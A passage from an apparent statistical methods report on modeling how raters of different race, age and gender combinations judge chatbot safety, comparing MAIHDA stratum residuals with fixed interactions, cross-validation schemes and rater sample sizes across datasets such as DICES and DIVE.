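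Separate scoring is also risky with raters because an error in a model's estimate of how strict a new person is affects all 350 of their ratings. In the DICES example, separate scoring would turn the expected gain of 1.1 from stratum residuals into about 124. An analyst who treated the 36,400 ratings as independent would calculate a standard error of about 16 and conclude that the evidence for a gain was very strong. The standard error calculated across the 104 raters is about 165, which is larger than the gain.

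Testing on new raters also takes more work. The obvious method is to leave out one rater at a time and refit the model each time. One of the models that Maurer and colleagues fitted to half of D3CODE took 11 days, so refitting it for each of its roughly 2,150 raters would take about 65 years on the same machine. Leaving out a tenth of the raters at a time would take ten refits, or about four months. In Vehtari's example, leaving out three rats at a time gave much the same results as leaving out one.

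Pareto-smoothed importance sampling, the standard shortcut for reusing the original fit, often fails here. It takes parameter values that are plausible given all the data and reweights them to approximate a model fitted without the held-out rater. As Riha and colleagues explain, those values include the rater's own effect, which the model estimated from the held-out ratings. The method has to give the most weight to values that fit those ratings badly, and such values are rare, so a few of them can determine the result. A Pareto k̂ diagnostic above about 0.7 indicates this problem. Riha and colleagues found that averaging over the rater's possible effects before reweighting makes the shortcut much more reliable. When each rater has only one effect, the average is over a single variable.

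### Leaving out whole strata

An analyst can go further and hold out an entire stratum, such as every young East Asian woman. This tests whether a model can predict ratings from identity combinations that are missing from the rater pool, as most are in DICES.

The stratum model has no advantage in predicting a missing stratum, because its best prediction is still the sum of the main effects. It does give a more realistic range of uncertainty, since it allows the stratum to depart from that sum. A saturated model with unpenalized coefficients can't make a prediction for a missing stratum. A fixed coefficient for East Asian women, however, can be estimated from the older age groups and applied to the youngest. If the coefficient of −0.78 that Homan and colleagues estimated is real and applies at every age, their model should predict the missing stratum best.

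Holding out individual raters and holding out whole strata therefore test different claims. A stratum model that predicts better only when other members of the stratum remain in the data has captured effects specific to those identity combinations. If a fixed interaction also improves prediction when the whole stratum is missing, it describes a pattern that several strata share. The second test will be imprecise because there are only 24 strata to hold out, one at a time.

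### Strictness and disagreement about particular items

So far the comparison has been about how strict raters are overall. But developers often want to know which replies a group finds unsafe. They can't learn this from a stratum residual, because it shifts all of a stratum's ratings by the same amount on the unobserved scale.

The lynching reply is an example. In the DICES interaction model, Black men in the third phase were 0.34 units stricter than White men, and Black women were 0.10 units stricter than White women. Among White raters, 36% called the reply unsafe, so differences of this size predict that at most 49% of Black men and 40% of Black women would do the same. In fact, 70% of Black raters did. Most of the gap between Black and White raters is specific to this conversation, and the model has no term for it.

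Homan and colleagues describe such a term, which would give each race its own coefficient for each conversation, but none of the models they report includes it. Maurer and colleagues considered letting the effects of predictors vary between raters or items but decided this was computationally infeasible with so many predictors. The basic model that Saakyan and colleagues used for eight datasets also has only general rater and item effects.

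The stratum-by-item effect wⱼₖ fills this gap, and it saves even more parameters than the stratum residual does. It adds one variance parameter, regardless of the number of strata or conversations. Four racial groups, three age groups and two genders make 24 strata, and fixed interactions between these strata and 350 conversations would take 23 × 349 = 8,027 coefficients. For all 288 possible strata and 1,340 conversations in DICES, they would take 384,293, nearly four times the number of ratings.

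One variance isn't enough, though, to answer a question about combinations. The reported split over the lynching reply was between Black and White raters, not between young Black women and everyone else. If the model has only a stratum-by-item effect, it will treat the reactions of Black men and Black women of every age group as separate draws that happen to agree. It will also count a purely racial difference as a difference between strata. An analyst should therefore include race-by-item, age-by-item and gender-by-item effects first, just as MAIHDA removes main effects before stratum residuals are interpreted. The model then has four variances instead of 8,027 coefficients, and only the stratum-by-item variance measures disagreement that the single categories can't explain.

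### How much of the disagreement is about particular items

Several findings suggest that these effects are worth modeling. In POPQUORN, Maurer and colleagues found no clear effect of any single rater characteristic, but hateful words raised older raters' offensiveness ratings more than younger raters'. Gender also interacted with the number of people a comment named. In D3CODE, women may have given higher toxicity ratings to comments with slurs related to prostitution. About a tenth of the items that Saakyan and colleagues examined seemed unsafe to only one cultural group, although some of those flags were probably due to chance.

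The gap on the lynching reply could also be due to chance. Only 23 Black and 25 White raters judged it, and the researchers picked it as an illustration. If race made no difference to anyone's ratings, an evenly divided conversation would still show a gap of at least 34 points about 2% of the time, which could produce up to seven such conversations among the 350 in the third phase. A stratum-by-item or race-by-item effect shrinks each gap according to how much the gaps vary across all the conversations. The model will pull the 34-point gap strongly toward the small overall difference between the groups if most gaps look like chance, and less strongly if many are wider than chance would produce.

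Saakyan and colleagues estimated each cultural group's verdict on each item separately, using the same flat prior. A random effect would use the other items to set that prior, which should reduce the number of false flags.

These effects are also easier to test than general strictness. Suppose σ²w is 0.04 in the third phase of DICES, which has 24 strata of about four raters each. The gap between two strata on a given conversation would then typically be about 0.28 units larger or smaller than their general gap, enough to raise the share of unsafe ratings from 36% to 47%. With continuous ratings, including these effects would improve the ELPD by about 80, with a standard error of about 13. Yes-or-no ratings carry less information, so the gain would be perhaps 35, which should still be detectable.

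This gain appears even when the test leaves out single ratings. From a rater's other 349 ratings, the model can estimate how strict they are in general, but not how their stratum reacts to the reply whose rating was left out. It can estimate that from the other members of the stratum. So the usual test can barely detect stratum residuals but can detect stratum-by-item effects quite well.

Estimating the effect requires several people from each stratum to rate the same item. The image dataset DIVE averages 32 ratings per image across 30 strata, or about one per stratum, so the model has little data to separate a stratum's reaction from an individual's. In PRISM, each person rated only their own conversation with a chatbot, so the data can't show how anyone else would have judged it.

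How items are assigned to raters can also create false effects. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, Maurer and colleagues found an interaction between being Hindu and the number of slang words, misspellings and non-Latin characters in a comment. Comments with many of these had happened to go to more Hindu raters, who tended to find them not hateful. This can't happen when every rater judges every item, as in the third phase of DICES.

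### A head-to-head test

That phase is therefore well suited to comparing the approaches. The table assumes the four racial groups, three age groups and two genders in the original recruitment plan. Every model also includes rater and item effects.

| Model | Identity terms | Fixed coefficients | Identity variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects | Race, age and gender | 6 | 0 |
| Chosen interactions | Adds race × gender and race × age | 15 | 0 |
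| Penalized interactions | Adds all interactions, under a horseshoe prior | 23 | 0 |
| Stratum intercepts | Main effects and a stratum residual | 6 | 1 |
| Single categories by item | Adds race-, age- and gender-by-item effects | 6 | 4 |
| Strata by item | Adds a stratum-by-item effect | 6 | 5 |

The first four models offer different explanations of raters' general strictness. The last two differ only in the stratum-by-item effect, so comparing them shows whether combinations of identities matter for particular items. If including that effect improves the model, the analyst should also add the by-item terms to the models with fixed interactions, so that the variation those terms explain isn't attributed to the stratum residual.

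All the models must use the same ratings, so researchers who drop raters with no recorded race from one model have to drop them from the rest. The models should also share a link function and the same priors for the terms they have in common. The horseshoe prior should apply only to the interactions, because otherwise it would shrink main effects that the other models don't. Researchers should choose their interactions before looking at these ratings. The coefficient for East Asian women can't count as a prediction here, because it came from DICES.

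For the main comparison, the analyst would divide the raters into ten groups with a similar mix of strata, leave out one group at a time, and score each left-out rater's ratings together. The standard error should come from differences between raters. A second comparison would leave out whole strata. A linear model may be good enough for trial runs, because when Maurer and colleagues compared linear and ordered probit versions of their POPQUORN model, the standardized estimates correlated at 0.91 or higher.

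Repeating the analysis with shuffled strata would also help. Orlikowski and colleagues used this control for their single-category groups. The main effects would still use each rater's recorded race, age and gender, so the shuffling would affect only the combinations.

The models will most likely tie on general strictness. Interactions probably account for only a few percent of the differences between raters, and 104 raters are too few to show which model captures them best. DIVE, with 636 raters, is better for that part of the test. With the variances assumed earlier, stratum residuals there would improve the score for new raters by about 6.5, with a standard error of 3.6, and again only if the residuals were known exactly.

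The by-item models are more likely to give a clear result. If race-, age- and gender-by-item effects improve the predictions and the stratum-by-item effect adds nothing, raters' identities matter for particular replies, but their combinations don't need to be modeled separately. If the stratum-by-item effect clearly improves the predictions further, that would be the strongest evidence yet for using strata, because no practical set of fixed coefficients could replace it.

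## How many raters each approach needs

The 104 raters in the third phase of DICES are probably too few to show whether stratum residuals or fixed interactions describe general strictness better. The number needed depends on the research question, since estimating every stratum's mean reasonably well takes far fewer raters than identifying which strata differ from what their main effects predict.

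Researchers in health and education have tested the methods on simulated data, where they know the true mean of every stratum. Each simulated person has one outcome, so a person in these studies corresponds to a rater, not a rating.

### False positives

In *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality*, Bell, Holman and Jones simulated 288 strata from six income groups, two sexes, six ethnic groups and four age groups. For each scenario, they generated 100 datasets of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 people and counted how often each model estimated a statistically significant departure for a stratum that had none.

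| True differences between strata | Model | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | A separate fixed effect for each stratum | About 5% of strata |
| None | Null model | None |
| Main effects | Null model | 0.1% to 4% |
| Main effects | Additive model | None |
| Main effects and one two-way interaction | Additive model | Some, but under 5% |

Testing 288 strata at the 5% level produces about 14 false discoveries per study. Recruiting more raters doesn't reduce that number, because the false positive rate is the same at any sample size.

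The last row shows a weakness of the stratum model, which uses a single variance for all the departures. A real interaction between income and age raises that variance, so the model shrinks every stratum less, including those the interaction doesn't affect. Bell and colleagues suggest adding all the two-way interactions as fixed effects, then all the three-way ones, and stopping once no variance remains between strata. But the model doesn't shrink fixed effects, so each one added has its own 5% risk of a false positive.

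Too little data can also produce a low rate of false positives. An additive model with three people per stratum will rarely show a significant departure from additivity, even when real departures exist.

### Where main effects beat a saturated regression

Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer compared the accuracy of different methods' estimates in *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes*. They crossed six characteristics to make 192 strata and simulated a yes-or-no outcome that affected about 3% or 15% of people. One characteristic had no effect. The others had main effects, and some also interacted in pairs or in a group of three. They generated 1,000 datasets at each sample size and measured how far each method's estimates were from the true rate in each stratum, weighting all strata equally.

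The table shows the results when all six characteristics were categorical. A regression converges when the software finds a stable solution.

| People | Average per stratum | Saturated regressions that converged, 15% outcome | Same, 3% outcome | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 16.7% | 48.0% | Main effects |
| 5,000 | 26 | 83.0% | 85.5% | Main effects |
| 50,000 | 260 | 100% | 100% | Saturated |
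| 200,000 | 1,042 | 100% | 100% | Saturated |

At the two smaller sample sizes, a model with only main effects was more accurate than the saturated regression, even though the researchers had built interactions into the data and counted only the saturated models that converged. MAIHDA was about as accurate as the main-effects model in these samples. With 50,000 people or more, both MAIHDA and the saturated regression were more accurate than the main-effects model.

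Sampling noise explains most of this. For the 15% outcome in a sample of 2,000, the standard deviation across datasets for a typical stratum was 13 percentage points for the observed rate, 2.2 for the estimate from main effects, and 2.4 for the MAIHDA estimate.

*Describing Intersectional Health Outcomes* (2022), by the same team, examined numerical outcomes using the same sample sizes and characteristics. MAIHDA was again among the more accurate methods in small samples, this time with two decision-tree methods. In large samples, nearly all the methods performed similarly. A rater's average over hundreds of items is closer to a numerical outcome than to a yes-or-no one, and numerical outcomes carry more information per person.

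In *Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes*, Van Dusen and colleagues used a number of strata closer to that in safety datasets. They took the average physics test scores of 20 strata from real data on 5,955 American students. Each stratum was a combination of race, gender and whether a student's parents had a bachelor's degree. They treated these averages as the true values and used them to simulate 1,000 datasets of each size, with students grouped into courses of 50. The table shows the average error in points on a 100-point test.

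| Students | Average per stratum | Saturated regression | MAIHDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The difference was greatest in the smallest stratum, Black women who were first-generation college students. In the datasets of 500 students, this stratum averaged 3.7 members, and MAIHDA reduced the error from 9.3 points to 4.9. With five students in a stratum, MAIHDA was about as accurate as the saturated regression with 20.

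Much of MAIHDA's advantage probably comes from its main effects, but Van Dusen and colleagues did not test a model with main effects alone. Fitting main effects directly to the 20 true scores leaves an average error of only 1.3 points. A real study would have a larger error because it has to estimate those effects from a sample, but the stratum residuals had little left to improve.

### Data that do not follow the stratum model

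A method should do well on data that match its assumptions, so a fair test needs data from another source. Leckie and colleagues' formulas assume that the additive MAIHDA model is true, so they don't provide a fair test. The model's developers accept, though, that real data will differ from it in some respects.

This objection applies less to the simulations, because none of the three studies drew the departures from a normal distribution. The equation printed in the physics study has a fixed coefficient for each interaction, chosen to match the real scores, although Leckie and colleagues describe the study as simulating data from the additive MAIHDA model. Mahendran's team and Bell's team also used fixed effects. MAIHDA's good results in these simulations therefore don't depend on the departures being exactly normal.

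They do depend on main effects describing most of the differences between strata. In the simulated physics data, main effects accounted for 79.6% of the variance between strata. MAIHDA was less accurate than the saturated regression in only four of the 60 comparisons (20 strata at three sample sizes), and in one of those the difference rounded to zero. The other three involved the two strata that departed most from their main effects. White women with a college-educated parent scored 3.8 points below what a main-effects fit to the true scores predicts, and first-generation White Hispanic women scored 3.1 points above. No other stratum departed by more than 2.2 points.

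The harm was small and appeared only in larger samples. With about six White Hispanic women in the sample, MAIHDA reduced the error for that group from 7.3 points to 5.2. With about 64, it increased the error from 2.3 points to 2.7, because the group's own average was already accurate enough that pulling it toward the main-effects prediction made it worse.

Mahendran and colleagues found larger errors when they repeated one scenario 1,000 times with the same effects. For the 15% outcome, the MAIHDA estimate in the worst stratum was off by 12 percentage points on average, and increasing the sample from 2,000 to 5,000 barely changed that. The main-effects model did equally badly, while a regression with exactly the right interactions was never off by more than 0.4 points on average. Analysts don't know the right interactions in practice, but the comparison shows how much knowing them would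 reduce the error.

Stratum residuals helped more when the outcome was common. In a scenario where about half of people had the outcome, the largest average error with 5,000 people was 57 points for the main-effects model and 18 points for MAIHDA. Safety ratings of borderline content are closer to this scenario than to a rare disease.

If main effects explain little of the variance between strata, a main-effects model loses its advantage over a saturated regression with very few raters per stratum. Szendey's (2024) dissertation, *Accounting for Intersectional Social Identities*, simulates education data with 14 strata. Nine have the same mean, and the other five differ from it by 0.6 to 1.2 standard deviations of the individual noise. Main effects explain only about 6% of the variance between the 14 means, so with strata of equal size, a saturated regression should outperform main effects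 with as few as two people per stratum. Nothing in the rating data so far suggests interactions that strong.

### Creating more strata from the same people

Adding a characteristic multiplies the number of strata and leaves fewer people in each, and the finer strata may not explain much more of the variation. In *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, Humbert (2024) used a survey of gender-based violence answered by more than 42,000 people at European universities and research organisations. Humbert calculated the VPC for all 255 possible combinations of eight characteristics. It ranged from 1% to 21% and had no detectable relationship with the number of strata.

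The choice of characteristics mattered much more, as these four combinations show:

| Characteristics | Strata | Average size | VPC, null | VPC, additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and age | 30 | 1,384 | 8% | 5% |
| Gender, age, and student or staff | 60 | 692 | 15% | 10% |
| Gender, age and sexual orientation | 174 | 229 | 6% | 4% |
| All eight | 1,120 | 34 | 11% | 5% |

Across all the combinations, those that included student or staff status had VPCs about 78% higher, and those that included sexual orientation had VPCs about 19% lower. These are survey data, so nobody knows the true variances. Some of the highest VPCs also came from combinations with only two or four strata, which makes the variance hard to estimate.

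When Humbert used all eight characteristics, 39% of the strata contained a single person and only 22% had ten or more. Humbert concludes that this is acceptable for measuring the overall variance between strata but not very informative about any particular stratum. Humbert cites guidance on minimum stratum size that ranges from about 5 people to 50.

Adding strata does not by itself make identity explain more, so an extra question about raters' identity is worth using to define strata only if there is reason to expect the answer to matter.

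### Raters per stratum

An example shows why the recommended minimums differ so much. Suppose raters' general leanings have a total variance of 1, the VPC is 10% and the PCV is 80%. Main effects then account for 0.08 of the variance, stratum residuals for 0.02 and differences between raters within strata for 0.90. For now, the example assumes there is no rating noise, as if each rater had judged enough items to reveal their leaning exactly.

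With n raters in a stratum, the reliability of its residual (the weight that its own data receive) is

R = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90/n) = n / (n + 45)

The last two columns below show how closely the predicted stratum means follow the true ones, using the formulas of Leckie and colleagues.

| Raters per stratum | Reliability of the residual | Correlation with true means, simple means | Correlation with true means, additive model |
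|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 45 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 180 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With 3.5 raters per stratum, the additive model already predicts the stratum means well, although it captures almost nothing about interactions. Main effects alone would give a correlation of 0.89 between predicted and true means. A saturated regression, which reproduces each stratum's observed mean, would need about 40 raters per stratum to reach 0.90. A high correlation is therefore no evidence that the model has detected interactions.

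The 0.90 is also optimistic for a small pool, because the formula assumes that the analyst knows the main effects exactly. If the analyst must also estimate the six main-effect coefficients from 104 raters in 24 equal strata, the correlation drops to about 0.74. Simple means would give 0.57.

Forty-five raters per stratum is also the number a saturated regression needs to match the accuracy of a main-effects model. The main-effects model's error for a stratum is that stratum's residual, which has a variance of 0.02. The saturated regression estimates each stratum by its simple mean, whose sampling error has a variance of 0.90/n, and the two variances are equal when n is 45. If the strata are the same size, the crossover is the same even when the analyst has to estimate the main effects. The health simulations fit this pattern, since main effects were more accurate at 10 and 26 people per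 stratum and less accurate at 260, although the exact crossover depends on the outcome.

The number of raters needed depends heavily on the assumed VPC and PCV. The table gives the number per stratum for a reliability of 0.5. A reliability of 0.8 requires four times as many.

| | PCV 60% | PCV 80% | PCV 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPC 5% | 48 | 95 | 380 |
| VPC 10% | 23 | 45 | 180 |
| VPC 20% | 10 | 20 | 80 |

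The number of raters needed depends on the share of variance that main effects leave between strata, VPC × (1 − PCV). A share of 2% requires about 45 to 48 raters, whether it comes from a VPC of 10% and a PCV of 80% or a VPC of 5% and a PCV of 60%. Detecting smaller interactions takes more raters.

Main effects explained about 5% of the variation in raters' leanings in the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues analysed. If the same is true of a new dataset, and the PCV lies in the usual range of 60% to 95%, each stratum would need between 26 and about 340 raters to reach a reliability of 0.5. A pilot study could narrow that range, but only if it were large enough to estimate the variance between strata.

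### Raters needed for one interaction

Researchers who name an interaction in advance need fewer raters, because they estimate one difference instead of 24. Suppose the pool has four racial groups, two genders and three age groups of equal size, with the same variance in every stratum. The next table gives the total number of raters needed for an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% level, a difference of half a standard deviation in raters' leanings.

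| Difference of half a standard deviation | Total raters |
|---|---|
| Between women and men | 113 |
| Between Black women of all ages and what main effects predict | 602 |
| Between young Black women and what main effects predict | 956 |

Here "what main effects predict" means the prediction from a model in which the group in question has its own coefficient, so the group's ratings don't affect its own baseline. A rater pool the size of the third DICES phase is nearly large enough for the first test and far too small for the others.

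The second row is the best case for fixed interactions. With 602 raters, each stratum has about 25, and a MAIHDA model with the variances assumed earlier would give each stratum's residual a weight of about 0.36. A fixed coefficient for Black women is estimated from all 75 of them and isn't shrunk. Pooling them across ages only works if the difference is similar at all three ages.

Half a standard deviation is also a very large interaction. A typical stratum residual in the illustrative calculation is 0.14 standard deviations, and detecting one that size among young Black women would take about 12,000 raters. MAIHDA doesn't remove this problem. With fewer raters, it shrinks the estimate close to zero, while a fixed-effect model gives a noisy one.

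The same arithmetic applies to the most promising interaction in DICES, the coefficient of −0.78 for East Asian women. Halving the width of its 95% interval would take about four times as many raters, or roughly 1,000, including nearly 100 who are East Asian.

### How existing pools compare

To compare datasets that record different identity categories, the table divides each pool evenly into 30 strata, the number in DIVE, and then into 120, as if researchers had added a characteristic with four categories. R is the reliability of a stratum residual under the illustrative variances.

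| Pool | Raters | Per stratum, 30 strata | R | Per stratum, 120 strata | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, third phase | 104 | 3.5 | 0.07 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| DIVE | 636 | 21 | 0.32 | 5.3 | 0.11 |
| Ali and colleagues (2025) | 1,095 | 37 | 0.45 | 9.1 | 0.17 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 50 | 0.53 | 13 | 0.22 |
| D3CODE | 4,309 | 144 | 0.76 | 36 | 0.44 |
| Toxicity comments | 17,280 | 576 | 0.93 | 144 | 0.76 |

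The third phase of DICES has an average of 4.3 raters per stratum when divided into 24 strata by race, age and gender, and a reliability of 0.09. The same 24 strata would need 1,080 raters in total to reach a reliability of 0.5, and 4,320 to reach 0.8. All 288 possible strata in the full dataset would need about 13,000 raters to reach 0.5.

DIVE is the best designed of these pools for studying combinations because its researchers deliberately filled every stratum. Even so, an additive model would discard about two-thirds of each observed departure. DIVE could still give a useful estimate of the overall variance between strata, because that estimate uses all 30 strata.

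The larger pools are less useful than their total rater counts suggest. D3CODE covers 21 countries, and crossing those with two genders and three age groups gives 126 strata of about 34 raters each. In PRISM, people rated their own conversations, so differences in how strict they are are confounded with differences in what they chose to talk about. The toxicity dataset has by far the most raters, but only about seven per demographic combination, which would give a reliability of 0.13.

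Real rater pools are also uneven, and the smallest strata are often the ones researchers most want to study. First-generation Black women made up about 0.75% of the simulated physics students. A random sample would need around 6,000 people to include 45 from a group of that size. Recruiting for each stratum separately avoids this, but some combinations may be hard to find even with a large budget.

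### More raters or more ratings

It is usually easier to ask the same raters for more ratings than to find new raters. For learning about a group's strictness, the extra ratings soon stop helping. The previous section's example gave rating noise twice the variance of raters' leanings, which makes it 2 on the present scale. If three people from a stratum each judge 1,000 items, the variance of their average is

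0.90/3 + 2/3,000 = 0.301

Almost all of that comes from having only three people. Their 3,000 ratings give very accurate estimates for each of them but very little information about their stratum. Ten people from the same stratum who judged one item each would give about the same precision for the stratum, with a variance of 2.90/10 = 0.29 (assuming the model has accounted for differences between items).

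The cost of adding a rater depends on what it takes to recruit, screen and train them. The table shows different ways to reach a reliability of 0.5 for one stratum, assuming that these steps cost as much per rater as 20 ratings.

| Ratings per rater | Raters | Ratings | Total cost, in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 145 | 3,045 |
| 7 | 59 | 415 | 1,600 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 350 | 45 | 15,850 | 16,750 |

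The cheapest number of ratings per person is

m = √(recruitment cost × noise variance / rater variance within strata)

with the recruitment cost measured in ratings. Here that is √(20 × 2 / 0.90), or about seven. If recruiting someone cost as much as 100 ratings, the best number would still be only 15. Collecting 350 ratings per person, as in the third phase of DICES, would be the cheapest way to measure strata's general strictness only if recruiting each rater cost as much as about 55,000 ratings.

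That phase was also meant to measure disagreement about each conversation, though. Under the 20-rating assumption, its budget would pay for about 1,425 raters judging seven conversations each, which would raise the reliability of a stratum residual from 0.09 to 0.50. But each of the 350 conversations would then have only about 28 ratings, roughly one per stratum, which is too few to estimate stratum-by-item effects.

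One solution is to collect as many ratings as before but spread them over more people. If 1,425 raters each judged about 26 conversations, every conversation would still have 104 ratings, and each stratum would have 59 raters instead of four. The reliability of the residuals would be about 0.55. The study would cost around 70% more than the original if recruiting a rater cost as much as 20 ratings, and nearly four times as much as the original if recruiting a rater cost as much as 100 ratings.

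Another option is to use fewer conversations. If 1,425 raters each judged seven conversations from a set of 60, each conversation would get about 166 ratings, or about seven per stratum. That stays within the original budget, but 60 conversations cover much less of what a chatbot might say.

Shorter sessions also make careless raters harder to detect, because it takes many ratings to distinguish signs such as repeated answers or unusual disagreement from chance. If researchers had to exclude the same share of raters as in the third phase of DICES (19 of 123), they would need to recruit nearly 1,700 to end up with 1,425 usable raters.

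## What a stratum residual means

A large positive stratum residual for young South Asian women in a MAIHDA model would mean that they call more replies unsafe than their race, gender and age separately predict. Social epidemiologists disagree about whether such a residual is an interaction effect and, if it is, what it shows about intersectionality. Recruiting more raters would make the estimate more precise but would not settle either question.

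### Choosing a reference point

*Math versus meaning in MAIHDA* (Lizotte, Mahendran and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on simulated data with known true effects. It found that MAIHDA's main effects described an artificial population in which every stratum is the same size. A stratum residual is a departure from those main effects, so the paper concluded that a residual alone doesn't show whether a group is advantaged or disadvantaged.

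Evans, Leckie and Merlo (2020) replied in the same journal with *Multilevel versus Single-Level Regression for the Analysis of Multilevel Information* and reran one of the simulations. The simulation has 100,000 people with five yes-or-no characteristics. Each characteristic adds 1 to the outcome, and having both of the first two adds another 1. Seventy per cent of people have the second characteristic, so the first adds 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 on average. An ordinary regression without interactions estimates 1.7, while MAIHDA estimates 1.5, as if only half of people had the second characteristic.

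The reference point changes the residuals too. The four invented strata that illustrated interactions at the start can show how. This time, White men call an average of 30% of replies unsafe, White women 40%, Black men 50% and Black women 76%. The pool has 40 White men, 40 White women, 10 Black men and 10 Black women. In this example, the standard deviation is 20 points among raters in the same stratum and 4 points among stratum residuals.

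| Reference point | Expected for Black women | Residual, White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men as the baseline | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +16 |
| Average over raters (ordinary regression) | 69.6 | +1.6 | −1.6 | −6.4 | +6.4 |
| Average over strata | 72 | +4 | −4 | −4 | +4 |
| MAIHDA, before shrinkage | 70.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 | −5.5 | +5.5 |
| MAIHDA, after shrinkage | 70.5 | +1.6 | −1.6 | −1.6 | +1.6 |

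The racial gap is 36 points among women and 20 among men, a difference of 16. Except in the first row, each residual before shrinkage is a share of that 16:

residual = ±16 × vⱼ / Σv

In an ordinary regression, vⱼ is 1/nⱼ, so the smallest strata have the largest residuals. For an average over strata, vⱼ is the same for all four. In MAIHDA, vⱼ is σ²u + σ²e/nⱼ, which is 26 for each White stratum and 56 for each Black stratum.

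An analyst could therefore use the same ratings to report an interaction for Black women of anywhere from 1.6 to 16 points. The difference between the two racial gaps is safer to report because it is 16 points in every row except the last, where shrinkage reduces it to about 6.

The table also supports the warning about advantage and disadvantage, because white men have a positive residual in four of the five rows even though they are the least strict group. Evans and colleagues agree with the critics on this point and recommend comparing strata by their total predicted values, which combine main effects and residuals.

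### Averages over people and averages over strata

Evans and colleagues rejected the claim that MAIHDA always treats strata as equal in size. The model weights each stratum by how precisely the data measure its mean. The weights are nearly equal when the strata are large or the VPC is high, because all the means are then precise. They are nearly proportional to the number of people in each stratum when the strata are small and the VPC is low.

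The critics' simulation was extreme. Strata accounted for 67% of the variance (the VPC), whereas the VPC is below 5% in most published applications, and even the smallest stratum had more than 1,000 people. Evans and colleagues lowered the VPC to 5% and then 1%, and drew smaller samples. MAIHDA's overall mean moved away from the average over strata (2.75) and toward the average over people (3.39).

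They consider this weighting a strength. An average over people mainly reflects the majority, and an average over strata gives a noisy estimate from a tiny group as much influence as a precise one. To test how much the choice matters, they built a constrained version of MAIHDA that takes its main effects from an ordinary regression and then divides what remains between strata and individuals. In the BMI data, its stratum residuals correlated at 0.98 with those of standard MAIHDA, so the published conclusions would have been much the same. In the critics' simulation, the correlation was 0.87.

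A drawback of precision weighting is that the reference point depends on sample size. If the invented pool had ten times as many raters, in the same proportions and with the same averages, the residual for Black women before shrinkage would fall from 5.5 to 4.3 points.

An average over raters isn't a natural reference point either, because researchers decide who is in the pool. The third phase of DICES aimed for equal numbers of raters from four racial groups, although these groups differ in size in the American population. If all strata have the same number of raters, though, all the averages are equal and it doesn't matter which one is used. The image dataset DIVE comes close to this, with 23 to 25 raters in each stratum.

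### What the critics now accept

*Clarifications on the Intersectional MAIHDA Approach* treats the matter as settled, partly because the critics' later research led them to change their initial assessment. Lizotte and Mahendran co-wrote *Intersectionality in quantitative research* (Bauer, Churchill and colleagues, 2021), a systematic review that listed MAIHDA among several promising methods for estimating outcomes in more than 100 strata. A year later, in *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes*, Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer recommended it for estimating stratum means at every sample size.

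These endorsements concern stratum means, which combine the fixed and random parts of the model. Lizotte and colleagues had already recommended combining the two in 2020. The 2022 simulations did not assess the residuals, and Mahendran and colleagues still described the interpretation of residuals as "contested". Proponents are also cautious about the term. In slides from July 2026, Evans puts an "approximately equal" sign between the stratum residual and the interaction effect.

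A stratum can have a high rate of an outcome and still fall below its main-effects prediction. Mahendran and colleagues divided 9,576 Americans into 60 strata, and 41.2% of the sample had high blood pressure. For Black men aged 60 or over with incomes above the poverty line, a main-effects regression predicted 76.5% and MAIHDA estimated 65.3%. The MAIHDA estimate was still far above the sample average, but the 11-point shortfall alone could suggest that these men were doing well. Some of the shortfall may not be an interaction, because the main-effects regression multiplied risks while MAIHDA added log-odds.

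### Collinearity, circularity and high PCVs

Wilkes and Karimi (2024), in *What does the MAIHDA method explain?*, argued that a stratum is a composite of individual characteristics, like socio-economic status, and not a context like a neighbourhood. In their view, MAIHDA therefore uses race and gender twice, once to define the strata and again as main effects, which makes the model collinear and redundant. They preferred ordinary regressions with interactions or with strata as fixed effects.

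Wilkes and Karimi had assumed that the main effects should reduce the variance within strata. *Clarifications* replies that the main effects belong to the stratum level, so they can't be expected to do this. But the estimates are the same whichever level the analyst assigns race and gender to, because everyone in a stratum has the same race and gender.

The collinearity objection fails for a different reason. If strata and main effects were all ordinary fixed effects, the software could add 10 points to the coefficient for women, subtract 10 from every stratum of women, and fit the data equally well. In MAIHDA, the stratum residuals come from a normal distribution centred on zero, so a solution that makes them needlessly large fits worse. In a linear model, the estimated main effects satisfy

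Σ (ȳⱼ − mⱼ) / (σ²u + σ²e/nⱼ) = 0

where ȳⱼ is a stratum's observed mean, mⱼ is the sum of its main effects, and the sum runs over all the strata in one category, such as all strata of women. Multiplying by σ²u turns each term into that stratum's shrunken residual. The residuals for all the strata of women therefore add up to zero, so they contain no leftover main effect of being a woman. The last row of the table is an example: the two residuals for women cancel out, as do the two for Black raters.

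Wilkes and Karimi also called it a "red flag" that adding main effects removes so much of the variance between strata. *Clarifications* answers that PCVs are usually above 80% because most inequalities are largely additive. If Black people have worse health than white people at every income level and in both genders, a main effect of race will account for most of the racial differences.

That answer is convincing for studies with many strata but less so for studies with few. Even if stratum means were random numbers, main effects would account for some of the variance between them, on average

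number of main-effect coefficients / (number of strata − 1)

This is only 3% for the 384 BMI strata and 12 coefficients, far below the actual PCV of 65%. It rises to 26% for 24 strata and six coefficients, and to 67% for a two-by-two table. Restricted maximum likelihood corrects for this, unlike ordinary maximum likelihood.

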